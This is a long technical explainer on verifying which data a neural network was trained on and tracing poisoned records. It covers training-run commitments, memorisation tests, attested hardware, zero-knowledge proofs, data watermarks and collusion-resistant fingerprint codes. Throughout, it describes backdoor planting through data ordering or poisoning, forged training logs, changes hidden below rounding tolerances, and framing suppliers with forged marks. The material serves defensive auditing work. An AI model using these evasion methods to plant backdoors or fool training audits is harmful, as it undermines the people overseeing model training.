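*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), from Germany's federal information security office, proposes using ordinary hashes and signatures to prove which data a model was trained on. Training from the same initial weights (the model's parameters), on the same records in the same order and with the same settings, should produce the same model. So the trainer commits to all these inputs, and the verifier repeats the training.

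The trainer puts the following into a Merkle tree and signs the root:

1. The network's design and initial weights.
2. The training method, with its settings and random seeds.
3. A numbered list of the records' hashes.
4. The numbers of the records in each batch, in order of use. (A batch is the group of records that the model learns from in one step.)

For a complete check, the verifier confirms the signature, recomputes the root, hashes the training data and compares the hashes with the list. The verifier then repeats the whole training run and compares the result with the model. Repeating the run takes as much computation as the original, and the trainer has to hand over all the data.

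Berghoff also describes a partial check that takes less computation. The trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run. For each checkpoint, the tree also includes the weights, the number of steps so far and the records used between it and the next one. Once the trainer has signed the root, the verifier randomly picks some of the intervals between checkpoints. For each interval, the trainer supplies the two checkpoints, the records and the hashes that link them to the root. The verifier then retrains from the earlier checkpoint and checks whether the result matches the later one.

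As with a random sample of stored records, the verifier may miss everything that was falsified. In Berghoff's example, the trainer falsifies five of the run's 2,500 intervals and the verifier reruns 50, so the trainer escapes detection about 90% of the time.

A trainer who tampers with only five of 2,500 intervals can do more damage by also lying about how many steps each one contained. The trainer might record an ordinary number when the program ran many more, all on poisoned data. The verifier can confirm the number in the tree only by rerunning that interval. Berghoff suggests making the verifier more likely to choose intervals with unusually large weight changes, but a careful attacker could alter the neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change out.

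Saving checkpoints also requires storage. Berghoff estimates that each checkpoint of a network with about 134 million weights takes at most 2 gigabytes, including the hashes and the optimiser's state, so 2,500 checkpoints would take up to about 5 terabytes. A model with 13 billion weights would need roughly 100 times as much, although a trainer could save fewer checkpoints and accept longer reruns.

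Berghoff says the scheme shows only that the stated data produced the model, so someone still has to check that data for poison. The paper presents a design without experiments, and it assumes that repeating a training run gives exactly the same weights, which is often untrue on the hardware used to train large models.

### Why the order belongs in the commitment

Each batch changes the weights a little, and the next batch acts on the changed weights, so the final model depends on which records appear together and when. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) showed that an attacker who controls only the order of the training data can stop a model from learning properly or plant a backdoor. To plant the backdoor, the attacker selects genuine records whose combined effect on the weights resembles that of a poisoned batch.

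The experiments show that a Merkle root over the dataset isn't enough, because the attack changes no records and every hash still matches. The attacker's code could sit in the storage system or in the program that shuffles the data, where someone inspecting the dataset wouldn't see it. The experiments used small image and text classifiers, so they don't show how well the attack would work on a large language model.

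Berghoff's tree includes the order, so a rerun would reveal an intruder who changed it after the trainer recorded it. It wouldn't reveal a trainer who chose a harmful order and recorded it accurately. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, take the choice away from the trainer by computing a random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

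Here d₁ to dₙ are the records and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. A public program turns the seed s into the initial weights and the order of the records. In the running example, changing one caption would put all 1,048,576 records in an unrelated order. The trainer can still try different values of r, which Choi and colleagues allow so that a developer can repeat an experiment. That leaves about 4.3 billion orders, and the trainer could find a useful one only by trial and error.

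### Forged histories and rounding errors

Choi and colleagues built on proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced for a different purpose in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). Jia and colleagues wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove they had trained it, and a company that outsources training to be able to confirm that the contractor did the work. The trainer logs checkpoints and the data records used between them, and the verifier reruns selected steps, much as in Berghoff's partial check.

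Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a log would take at least as much computation as training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, concluded that forging one can take much less and that nobody can yet design a provably robust check.

A trainer hiding its training data is also harder to catch than a model thief. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which considers how to verify rules on large training runs, points out that the trainer has the true history and can edit it. The trainer may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than the training itself cost. In a crude forgery, the trainer claims that the "random" initial weights were already those of the finished model, leaving little training to explain. Choi and colleagues' seed prevents this because the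 initial weights have to follow from the dataset's hash. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests having the trainer commit to the settings and batches before training starts, because there is no finished model yet to fit a false history to.

Rounding makes all of these checks less precise. A GPU, the type of processor that does most AI training, adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary. Because computers round after each addition, the totals differ slightly, and over many steps the differences grow. An honest rerun may therefore end at slightly different weights, so the verifier has to accept anything close enough. Choi and colleagues measure closeness as:

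‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) < ε

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the checkpoints at the start and end of the interval, and Ŵᵢ is the verifier's version of the second one. The formula divides the gap between Wᵢ and Ŵᵢ by the average distance the weights moved during the interval. Honest trainers fail if the limit ε is too low, but a limit that is too high lets a dishonest trainer hide changes below it.

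*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to control the noise that hardware introduces into training. The trainer computes at higher precision, rounds the results and stores the rounding decisions, which an auditor then uses to repeat the training and get the same results. This slows training, takes extra storage and requires an auditor whom everyone trusts. The paper leaves distributed training, which large models depend on, to future work.

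### Looking for memorised records

Rerunning even a few intervals of a large run is expensive, so Choi and colleagues developed a cheaper test. It uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a record. A model usually predicts a record better just after training on it, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a record d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out records − loss on d

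If the trainer's log is accurate, the records it lists for a training interval should on average show the highest memorisation at the checkpoint at the end of that interval. The verifier can check this by testing a random 1% of the records at every checkpoint.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, which the team trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 intervals. The test detected a log that joined two separate training runs, because the model showed no sign of having memorized the records from before the join. It also detected checkpoints made by blending two sets of weights. When the team left out 5% of an interval's records, the results differed consistently from those of an honest run. The underlying pattern also appeared in Pythia language models with up to 1 billion parameters.

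Choi and colleagues estimate that these tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training. This excludes retraining, and rerunning one of the 18 intervals would add nearly 6%.

Undeclared additions are the main weakness, because the verifier can't test for memorisation of records that the trainer never disclosed. When the team added 5% computer code to one interval of ordinary text, the memorisation test found nothing. But the weights moved unusually far, and repeating the training for that interval confirmed the discrepancy. A trainer could hide the extra movement by leaving out as many declared records as they add, though the memorisation test might then reveal the omissions. Choi and colleagues say their method can't detect small additions or inserted backdoors.

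It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, an important part of how companies now train their leading models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Those attempts don't exist before training starts, so nobody can derive the data's order from its hash.

### Letting the hardware vouch for the run

A verifier can avoid rerunning any of the training by relying on a trusted execution environment (or secure enclave), which even the computer's operating system can't read or alter. The hardware signs a report, called an attestation, that contains a hash of the program running inside. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that training a large model entirely within a protected CPU is often impractical. Its design keeps the model and the checking program on the protected CPU, sends the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU, and recomputes a random part of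 the results.

Newer GPUs can join the protected area themselves. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between the CPU and the GPUs and among the GPUs. The verifier checks a signed report from each kind of processor, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after those checks succeed.

Hardware attestation reports identify the program that ran but not necessarily the data it used. The program has to hash every record it loads, compare the result with the committed dataset, and add the hashes of the dataset and the finished weights to a signed statement. The verifier also has to read the program's code, because the hardware confirms only that this program ran. A program that loads a second folder without reporting it would still get a valid attestation.

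The verifier doesn't need to see the training data, but has to trust the chip makers and the physical security of the machines. The trainer often owns those machines, and anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge its reports.

Attestation seems to add the least overhead of the options for large models, although the clearest figures come from running finished models rather than training them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, reports that the encrypted link between CPU and GPU adds less than 7% overhead for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Training across many GPUs could add more, because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every step.

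### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the data or the weights. The trainer commits to the hidden numbers, then expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials. The verifier checks the equations at random points, where a false result would almost certainly fail. Functions that don't reduce easily to addition and multiplication need lookup tables. The calculation uses whole numbers of limited size, which avoids the rounding problem but only approximates ordinary training.

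*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang et al., 2025) applied this to LoRA fine-tuning of models with up to 13 billion parameters. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. For the largest model, OPT-13B, proving one training step on one example took 249 seconds, and computing the commitments took another 554 seconds. Verification took 3.7 seconds. At that rate, proving a pass over 10,000 examples would take one GPU about 93 days, although larger batches or reusable commitments might reduce this.

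The proofs cover the model's predictions, the calculation of the corrections and the update to the matrices. Liao and colleagues don't list batch selection among the proved steps. To show that the examples came from a particular dataset, the trainer would also have to prove that each one is included under the dataset's Merkle root, that the run used every record and that it followed the committed order.

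Proving ordinary training, in which every weight can change, is harder still. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system called Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image model with only 10.1 million parameters.

Liang and colleagues' own system is much faster, taking an estimated 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model. But it doesn't prove anything about the training data, despite the words "proof of training" in the paper's title. The trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the proof confirms the model's score on it. This stops a trainer from tuning the model to a known test. An auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger would still see a normal score. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the result as a guarantee of safety or provenance.

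| Approach | What the verifier must see | What the verifier must trust | Largest model and reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rerunning and memorisation tests | Weights, code and training data, or the parts under test | That the sample and the tolerance don't conceal changes | Choi and colleagues: 1 billion parameters; 1.3% of training computation, plus any reruns |
| Attested hardware | The program's code, the signed reports and the hashes | The chip makers and the machines' physical security | *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*: 70 billion parameters with almost no overhead, but not for training |
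| Zero-knowledge proof | Commitments and the proof | The cryptography, and that the proved statement includes the dataset | Liao and colleagues: 13 billion parameters; about 13 minutes per example for LoRA |

### Would anyone notice 250 extra records?

Souly and colleagues' study used 250 poisoned documents. A complete rerun of training with exact arithmetic would expose that many undeclared records, because the final weights would differ. An attested program that accepts only listed records would refuse to load them. A zero-knowledge proof would fail to verify if it covered every training step and tied every record to the committed dataset. Choi and colleagues' tests would probably miss the records, because the smallest addition they tried was about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as many as in the 250 documents.

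A verifier who reruns only part of the training can miss added records. Suppose the trainer in the running example uses batches of 1,024 records and saves a checkpoint every 16 steps. One pass over the data then has 64 intervals of 16,384 records each. If all 250 extra records are in one interval, a verifier who reruns six intervals has a 9% chance of choosing it. If the trainer spreads them over 25 intervals, ten in each, the chance of rerunning at least one of those intervals rises to 96%. But ten extra records among 16,384 may change the weights so little that the verifier attributes the difference to rounding. If reruns were exact, rounding could not explain any difference, so Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's work on rounding is more useful against small additions than a better choice of intervals would be.

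The verifier also has to check what happened before and after the run. A proof of fine-tuning doesn't cover the original model, which may already contain a backdoor. After an honest run, the developer could train the model on 250 more records and release that version instead. A customer who receives the weights can detect this by hashing them and comparing the result with the final checkpoint in the signed record. A customer who can only query the model over the internet would need separate evidence, such as an attestation from the server, that the answers come from the verified model.

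## Marking each source's data so that a copy can be traced

To use a signed provenance record, an investigator has to match the data to one of its entries, but ordinary handling can make that impossible. A script may save every photograph at a new quality setting, a website may strip the metadata, or someone may merge several deliveries and renumber their records. The files' hashes then no longer match any in the provenance record.

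An artificial fingerprint is part of the content, so it stays with each copy. If supplier 5's photographs carry a hidden code, a developer who finds a re-encoded copy of one in an unlabelled folder can still read the code and trace the picture to supplier 5's delivery.

### Marking deliveries and marking copies

A developer can mark data as it arrives, using a different code for each supplier. The running example needs eight codes, and all 131,072 images from supplier 5 carry the same one. Reading the code later shows which supplier's delivery an image came from.

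A developer can also mark data before sending it out. Suppose three contractors write captions for the same images. If each contractor's copy has a different code and altered images turn up later, the developer can use the code to tell whose copy they came from. A supplier code couldn't distinguish between the contractors, because all three handled the same deliveries.

Li, Swarup and Jajodia (2005), in *Fingerprinting Relational Databases*, call a mark that identifies the data's owner a watermark and one that identifies the recipient a fingerprint. Most research on these marks is about piracy, where a seller wants to know which buyer resold the data. A pirate wants to remove the mark, but someone who poisons data may prefer to leave it in because it identifies somebody else.

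### Images

Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, mark images with a pair of neural networks. The encoder E takes an image x and a 100-bit code w, and produces a nearly identical image that contains the code. The decoder takes an image and estimates each bit. The team trains the two networks together on random codes to minimise:

−(1/n) Σₖ [wₖ log ŵₖ + (1 − wₖ) log(1 − ŵₖ)] + λ‖E(x, w) − x‖²

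Here n is the number of bits, and ŵₖ is the decoder's estimate of bit k. The sum is large when the decoder misreads the code, and the last term is large when the encoder visibly changes the picture. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Once trained, the encoder can put any code into any image without retraining.

The decoder read the codes in marked test photographs with 100% accuracy. The team mainly wanted to know whether a model trained on marked images reproduces the code, so they tested resistance to editing on 128 × 128 pixel pictures generated by such a model. At least 75% of the bits were still correct after JPEG compression at quality 50, or after cropping to the central 86 × 86 pixels, which discards more than half the picture. Mild blur and noise also left the code readable. Marked photographs served as the upper limit for accuracy in these tests, and stronger edits made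 their codes hard to read too.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with pairs of marked and unmarked images could train a network to remove the mark. They assume that outsiders don't have the encoder and so can't produce such pairs. That assumption is weak for photographs from the web, because a contractor can look up the unmarked originals.

### Tables

In *Watermarking Relational Databases*, Agrawal and Kiernan use a secret key to set certain bits of certain values in table columns that can tolerate small errors. A test shows only whether the data was marked with a particular key, so tracing eight suppliers would take eight keys and a separate test for each.

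Li and colleagues extended the method to store any code under a single key. For each row, a program feeds the secret key and the row's unique identifier into a pseudorandom generator, which determines:

1. whether to mark the row;
2. which column to mark;
3. which of the value's low-order bits to set;
4. a mask bit, which is 0 or 1;
5. which bit of the code to store there.

The program combines the code bit with the mask bit by XOR and writes the result into the chosen bit of the value. The mask makes the written bits look random even if the code is mostly zeros. About half of the marked values don't change, because the chosen bit already has the right value. To read the code, the program uses the key to find the same positions, removes the masks and takes a majority vote for each code bit. It doesn't need the original table.

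Storing several copies of each bit protects the code when rows are deleted. Suppose a table has 131,072 rows and stores a 64-bit code with 20 copies of each bit, which uses about one row in 100. If someone deletes 80% of the rows at random, the chance that a given bit loses all its copies is 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%. The chance of losing at least one of the 64 bits is 52%. With 50 copies of each bit, that chance falls to 0.09%. SBA Research's *Fingerprinting Relational Data Sets* (2020) therefore recommends a shorter code with more copies.

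Categorical columns, such as occupation, have no low-order bits to store a fingerprint in. *NCorr-FP* (Šarčević, Rauber and Mayer, 2025) marks such columns by finding similar records and replacing the chosen value with one that is common among them to store a 1, or rare among them to store a 0. The paper reports 100% detection confidence on a benchmark dataset after an attacker removed up to 80% of the records or 70% of the columns.

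*TableMark* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) marks synthetic tables instead. It sorts the original rows into clusters and uses a secret key to pair them. It then generates a table in which the relative sizes of the two clusters in each pair store one bit. Shuffling the rows does not affect the mark. However, the mark can identify only a whole table or a large part of one, because a few hundred rows are too few to show reliably which cluster in a pair was larger.

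### Text

Text has less room for a mark. A program with a secret key can choose between interchangeable wordings, such as "big" and "large", and store one bit with each choice. A short caption may offer no such choice, so the program has to spread the mark over many captions. Invisible Unicode characters can hold more bits, but a cleaning script that normalises the text may delete them.

A supplier that writes captions with a language model can add a mark during generation. At each word, the program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half. Anyone with the key can then count how many words came from the favoured halves. The share is about 50% in ordinary text and noticeably higher in marked text.

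Paraphrasing with another model can remove either kind of wording mark. Some developers rewrite their training text as part of routine cleaning, so they may have to mark it again.

### Fragile marks

The marks described so far are robust, meaning they are supposed to remain readable after edits. A fragile mark breaks wherever someone alters the data, so the break shows where the alteration is.

To add a tamper-detecting watermark to a greyscale image, a program can divide the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. For each block, it uses a secret key to compute an HMAC over the seven high-order bits of every pixel, the image's identifier and the block's position. It then writes 64 bits of the result into the lowest bits of the block's 64 pixels, which changes each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 256. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the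 stored bits. If an attacker pastes a small white square onto the picture as a backdoor trigger, the blocks under the square fail and the others pass. Including the identifier and position prevents the attacker from covering the change with an intact block from elsewhere.

A Merkle tree can identify which image was altered. A fragile mark also shows which part of the image changed, and it doesn't require a separate list of hashes. But saving the image as a JPEG breaks the mark in almost every block, so fragile marks are useful mainly for data in lossless storage. A developer who wants both a robust mark and a fragile one should insert the robust mark first, because it changes pixels throughout the image and would break a fragile mark already there.

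### How many matching bits are enough

Suppose the decoder reads 100 bits from a picture, and 80 of them match supplier 5's code. An unrelated picture would match about 50 by chance. If each bit is equally likely to match or not, the probability of k or more matches among n bits is:

p = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits match. The probability that 80 or more of 100 bits match by chance is about 5.6 in 10 billion. Yu and colleagues accept 75 matches, which raises the probability to 2.8 in 10 million.

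These figures apply to one comparison with one code. If a developer compares the picture with N innocent candidates' codes, the probability that at least one matches is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

This is close to Np while Np is small.

| Matches required out of 100 | 1 candidate | 8 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 1 million candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | 1 in 23 | About 1 in 3 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
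| 75 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 440,000 | 1 in 3,500 | About 1 in 4 |
| 80 | 1 in 1.8 billion | 1 in 220 million | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 1,800 |

Fifty-nine matches would meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, but that standard is far too lenient here. A threshold of 75 is high enough for eight suppliers but too low for a platform with a million contributor accounts. The threshold should also rise with the number of pictures screened. A developer who screens a million unmarked pictures against eight codes should expect about two false matches at a threshold of 75. At a threshold of 80, the chance of any false match is about 1 in 220.

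The calculation holds even if the decoder's output isn't random, as long as the developer picked the code at random, because such a code will match any unrelated string in about half the positions. But a decoder may produce similar strings for many unmarked pictures, and a code that happens to resemble those strings would falsely match many of those pictures. The developer should therefore test each code on a large set of unmarked pictures before issuing it. Yu and colleagues report no errors in tests that included 4,000 real images, but a sample of that size can rule out only error rates above roughly 0.075%.

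They also call 1 − p the "verification confidence", which could mislead readers. A small p makes coincidence an unlikely explanation for the match, but it doesn't rule out a forged code, which would match perfectly.

When compression has damaged the code, several pictures together can still identify the source. If the decoder reads each bit correctly only 70% of the time, a single picture does not reach the threshold. A majority vote over 25 such pictures gets each bit right about 98% of the time, if the errors are independent and all the pictures carry the same code.

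Li and colleagues' table scheme requires an exact match instead, so a single missing bit can make it fail. Suppose an investigator has only 250 rows from a table that carries a 64-bit code, with one row in five marked. The roughly 50 marked rows would cover about 35 of the 64 bits. Exact matching fails, but the probability that all 35 would agree with a given supplier's code by coincidence is about 1 in 34 billion.

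### When contractors compare their copies

Contractors with differently marked copies can collude by comparing them and editing the places where they differ. The cryptographers Dan Boneh and James Shaw analysed this attack by assuming that colluders can detect a code bit only where their copies differ, so they can't change a bit that is the same in all of them. They called this the marking assumption. Li and colleagues' tables satisfy this assumption because each code bit occupies the same positions in every copy.

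Colluders can still combine their codes into one that belongs to none of them and might belong to an innocent person. Li and colleagues give the example of three people with the codes 110, 101 and 011, who produce 111 by taking the majority value at each position.

Boneh and Shaw designed codes that can expose a colluder even when buyers combine their copies to hide the marks, but these codes are very long. For 1,000 buyers and a 1% chance of accusing the wrong one, Li and colleagues calculate that the code needs 51,695 bits against two colluders, 317,185 against three and 1,098,622 against four.

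Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced the length to roughly the square root of Boneh and Shaw's and proved that only a constant factor of further improvement was possible. His method works as follows:

1. For each position i in the code, the developer draws a secret probability pᵢ, usually close to 0 or 1.
2. Each contractor's bit at that position is 1 with probability pᵢ, independently of everyone else's.
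3. When a suspicious copy turns up, the developer reads its code and scores every contractor. Wherever the copy has a 1, a contractor whose own bit is 1 gains √((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) points, and a contractor whose bit is 0 loses √(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). Positions where the copy has a 0 don't count.
4. The developer accuses anyone whose total exceeds 20c⌈ln(1/ε)⌉.

Here c is the largest number of colluders the code must withstand, and ε is the acceptable chance of accusing a particular innocent contractor. The brackets mean rounding up.

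A contractor's score rises more for sharing a rare bit with the copy than for sharing a common one. At a position where pᵢ is 0.1 and the copy has a 1, a contractor whose bit is also 1 gains three points, and one whose bit is 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent contractor's expected gain is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓, which is zero. The colluders can't change this, because they don't know the innocent contractor's bits.

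The code needs this many bits:

m = 100c²⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

For three colluders and an ε of one in a million, ln(1/ε) is 13.8, which rounds up to 14, so the code has 12,600 bits. The accusation threshold is 840 points. An innocent contractor's score averages zero, with a standard deviation of at most 112. The three colluders' scores average about 1,300, whichever bits they change, so at least one of them should exceed the threshold, though the others may score below it. Since ε applies to each innocent person separately, the chance of a false accusation among 1,000 contractors could reach one in a thousand.

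In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues note that Tardos proved the guarantee with these constants for codes designed to resist seven or more colluders. A developer who wants the proven guarantee can design for seven, which takes 68,600 bits. Škorić and colleagues also found that the constants were too cautious. When scores approximately follow a normal distribution, codes about a fifth as long achieve typical error rates. That would reduce 12,600 bits to about 2,500, although the approximation works best for large groups of colluders.

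Even the shorter codes need a lot of data. At 100 bits per image, a 12,600-bit code takes 126 images. Škorić and colleagues cite a typical capacity of seven bits per minute for video, so the same code would need 30 hours of footage. In the running example, Contractor 2's copy has more than enough images to hold the code, but 250 altered images might not contain all of it. If the developer assigns the 126 segments to images at random, 250 images would cover about 86% of the segments.

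Changing the threshold for accusing a recipient can undermine the guarantee. Šarčević and colleagues use Tardos codes and report reliable detection when up to 25% of recipients collude. Tardos's threshold is fixed regardless of how other recipients score, but theirs is a chosen number of standard deviations above the recipients' average. If 1,000 recipients were all innocent and their scores followed a normal distribution, a threshold of three standard deviations would lead to one or two false accusations.

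Colluders can also attack learned image marks, which spread the code across the whole picture, by averaging the pixels of their copies. Trappe, Wu and Liu designed codes to counter this attack. *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting* (2025) describes codes that can identify every colluder, as long as their number stays below a set limit. A developer would have to test whether a decoder like Yu and colleagues' still reads the shared bits correctly after averaging.

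Many fingerprinting schemes don't address collusion. *ZK-Trace* (2026) notes that two systems for marking jointly trained models, FedTracker and DUW, give each participant a fingerprint but use no collusion-secure code. Xia and colleagues assume the attacker has only one marked table, so their threat model doesn't cover buyers who compare their copies.

### Four ways to tamper with marked data

Suppose an intruder breaks into the developer's storage and alters 250 marked images from supplier 5. A robust mark survives small edits, so the decoder still reads supplier 5's code. The code correctly identifies where the images came from, but the supplier played no part in altering them. The code identifies a channel, which may include a company, its staff, its own suppliers and anyone who handled the data later. To find when the images changed, the developer needs the hashes recorded at each handover.

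A code for one contractor's copy narrows the search further, to the people and machines with access to that copy. The contractor may still be innocent, since someone could have stolen the copy from its server. If the intruder rewrites only the captions, the image marks remain readable and can't be used to detect the change.

If the 250 images were already poisoned on arrival, the developer's encoder marks them like all the others. If the poisoned images are later found by other means, the developer can use the marks to trace them to a delivery, even after re-encoding. Supplier 5 provided an eighth of the dataset, so about 31 of 250 images chosen at random would carry its code. If 240 of the poisoned images carry it, the poison almost certainly came from supplier 5's delivery.

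If an outsider injects 250 unmarked images, they carry no code to trace. In a dataset where every legitimate image should carry a mark, a missing mark is a warning sign, but an unreliable one, because processing can make legitimate marks unreadable. If that happened to 0.1% of legitimate images, the developer would have about 1,050 false alarms alongside the 250 injected images. Comparing the files with a complete list of hashes finds the additions without these false alarms, as long as nobody has re-encoded the files.

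Unmarked data can also cause a false accusation. Li and colleagues point out that Boneh and Shaw's tracing algorithm always returns exactly one culprit, even when the data contains no mark. They solve this by adding a shared string to every copy and running the tracing algorithm only if that string is intact. With a 40-bit string, unmarked data passes this check less than once in a trillion attempts.

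An attacker may also forge a mark to frame another source. An insider with the encoder and the list of codes can put supplier 3's code into any poisoned image, and the decoder's output will match that code perfectly. An outsider who has both a marked image and its original might do the same by subtracting the original from the marked version and adding the difference to a poisoned image. This could work because all of a supplier's images carry the same code. Yu and colleagues' tests of robustness and secrecy don't cover this attack.

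Giving every record its own code makes copied marks easier to detect. The developer can compute each code as the first 100 bits of an HMAC over the supplier's name and the record's identifier. If an attacker copies a mark from one image to another, the code still identifies the original record, and the developer can compare the two images and see that they differ. When the identifier is missing, the developer has to compare the bits read from the image with all 1,048,576 codes. If a match requires at least 80 of the 100 bits to agree, the chance of a false match is about 1 in 1,700 for each image.

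Even a genuine mark can be hard to use in a dispute. The developer made all the copies, so an accused contractor can claim that the developer leaked or altered one of them. Li and colleagues also describe an attack in which someone tries many keys until one produces a valid code from existing data, and the contractor could claim that the developer found its evidence this way. The developer can answer that claim by getting a timestamp for a hash of the key and the code list before sending out any copies. The timestamp doesn't disprove a claim that the developer planted the mark.

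Most table marks depend on a secret key. If the developer has to reveal the key as proof, anyone who learns it can find the marks and remove or forge them. Li and Deng's *Publicly Verifiable Ownership Protection for Relational Databases* proposes an alternative that anyone can check, but it proves ownership rather than identifying who received a copy.

### Marking before hashing

The developer has to take the reference hash after inserting the marks. Otherwise, up to 131,072 of the hashes for supplier 5's images would stop matching, and 250 malicious changes would be lost among them. A workable order is:

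1. Check the delivery against the supplier's signed manifest while the files are unchanged.
2. Insert the robust mark, followed by the fragile mark if there is one.
3. Hash the marked records and build a Merkle tree.
4. Sign a provenance record that contains the roots from before and after marking, the encoder's version and a hash of the code.

If the encoder uses no randomness, a second machine can rule out tampering between the first check and the new hashes by repeating the marking and comparing the roots.

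Each contractor's copy needs its own Merkle tree, because the marks make the files different. If an unaltered image from one copy turns up elsewhere, its SHA-256 hash will appear only on that contractor's list, so the developer can identify the copy without running the decoder. Re-encoding the image changes its hash, so the developer then has to decode the mark to identify the copy.

The developer should keep the unmarked originals offline, where few people can reach them. The developer needs the originals to repeat the marking step, but an attacker could pair them with the marked versions to train a network that removes the marks.

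## Fingerprints that survive training

Sometimes an investigator has only the finished model, because the developer has deleted the training data or refuses to show it. The investigator may still be able to tell that the model was trained on marked data, because the training can change the model in a way that a test detects. Whether it does depends on the mark and the kind of model.

### Image generators that reproduce the code

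Yu and colleagues marked image generators with a method they called "artificial fingerprinting". They used an encoder to hide the same 100-bit code in every image of a training set, trained a generator on those images in the usual way, and ran a decoder on the pictures it produced. They tried five types of generator on photographs of faces, bedrooms, animals and other subjects. The decoder got 93% of the bits right for a generator called ProGAN trained on bedrooms, and at least 98% in every other setting. A random code would match 93 or more of the 100 bits less than once in 10¹⁹ attempts.

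Two older methods, which hide data by altering the frequency coefficients of a JPEG file, left almost no readable mark in the generator. The team recovered 51% and 53% of the bits, and guessing gives 50%. A mark that is easy to read from the data may therefore not survive training. These generators are trained to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. The team suggests that they copy the low-level patterns the second network can detect, and that it can detect a neural encoder's patterns but not hand-crafted ones.

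Yu and colleagues wanted to trace deepfakes to their source rather than detect poisoned data. A company that publishes a generator would embed a different code in its training set for each version it releases, so that it could later tell which version had produced a fake picture. In a test with four separately marked generators, the decoder matched every picture to the right one.

Each of those generators learned from images that all carried a single code. In the running example, supplier 5's images would make up an eighth of the training set, and the other seven eighths would carry seven other codes. The experiments don't show which code, if any, a generator trained on that mixture would reproduce.

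### A secret direction in a classifier

A classifier outputs labels, so there is no output image from which to decode a fingerprint. Ordinary watermarks in the training data don't help, because the classifier learns only patterns that help tell the classes apart. *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) introduces a mark that does help tell them apart, so it leaves a trace in the classifier's weights.

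The classifier first turns an image x into a feature vector φ(x). It then multiplies that vector by a weight vector w for each class and chooses the class with the highest result. The marking and the test work as follows:

1. For each class, the data's owner picks a random secret direction u, a vector of length 1.
2. A program changes the pixels of some images in the class very slightly, so that their feature vectors shift in the direction u. The labels stay the same.
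3. Someone trains a classifier on the data. The marked images of a class all share a small component along u, so training tilts that class's w towards u.
4. The owner measures the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

c(u, w) = u·w / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

If the classifier never learned from the marked images, u is a random direction. With d features, the cosine averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. The team marked the images with ResNet-18, a network with 512 features, so the standard deviation is about 0.044. A cosine of 0.2 or more would occur by chance about three times in a million.

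The tilt in any one class may be much smaller than that, so the test combines the p-values of all k classes by Fisher's method:

Z = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

Without marked data, Z follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. If each of 1,000 classes gives an unremarkable p-value of 0.3, the combined p-value is below one in a billion, because unmarked data would almost never produce p-values this low in all 1,000 classes.

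A network trained from scratch arranges its features differently from the network used to make the marks. The owner therefore runs unmarked images through both networks, fits a linear map from the new features to the old ones, and uses that map to convert the weights before testing them.

The team marked 1% of ImageNet, or about 12,800 of its 1.28 million photographs, and trained a new ResNet-18 on the whole set. The test detected the mark with a p-value of about 0.0001, and the classifier's accuracy barely changed. With the same 1% marked, two other networks gave even lower p-values, but a third, VGG-16, reached only 0.007. A ResNet-18 trained without random cropping of the images gave 0.22, which is no evidence of the mark. On Places205, a dataset of scenes, the team had to mark 10% of the images.

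These tests require the model's weights. An owner who can only query the model can check whether it makes smaller errors on marked images than on unmarked ones, but this worked only when at least 20% of the data was marked. The owner can also train a copy of the model on its outputs and test the copy, which worked with 2% of the data marked. That takes very many queries, and the model must return its full list of probabilities.

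### Testing a model through its predictions

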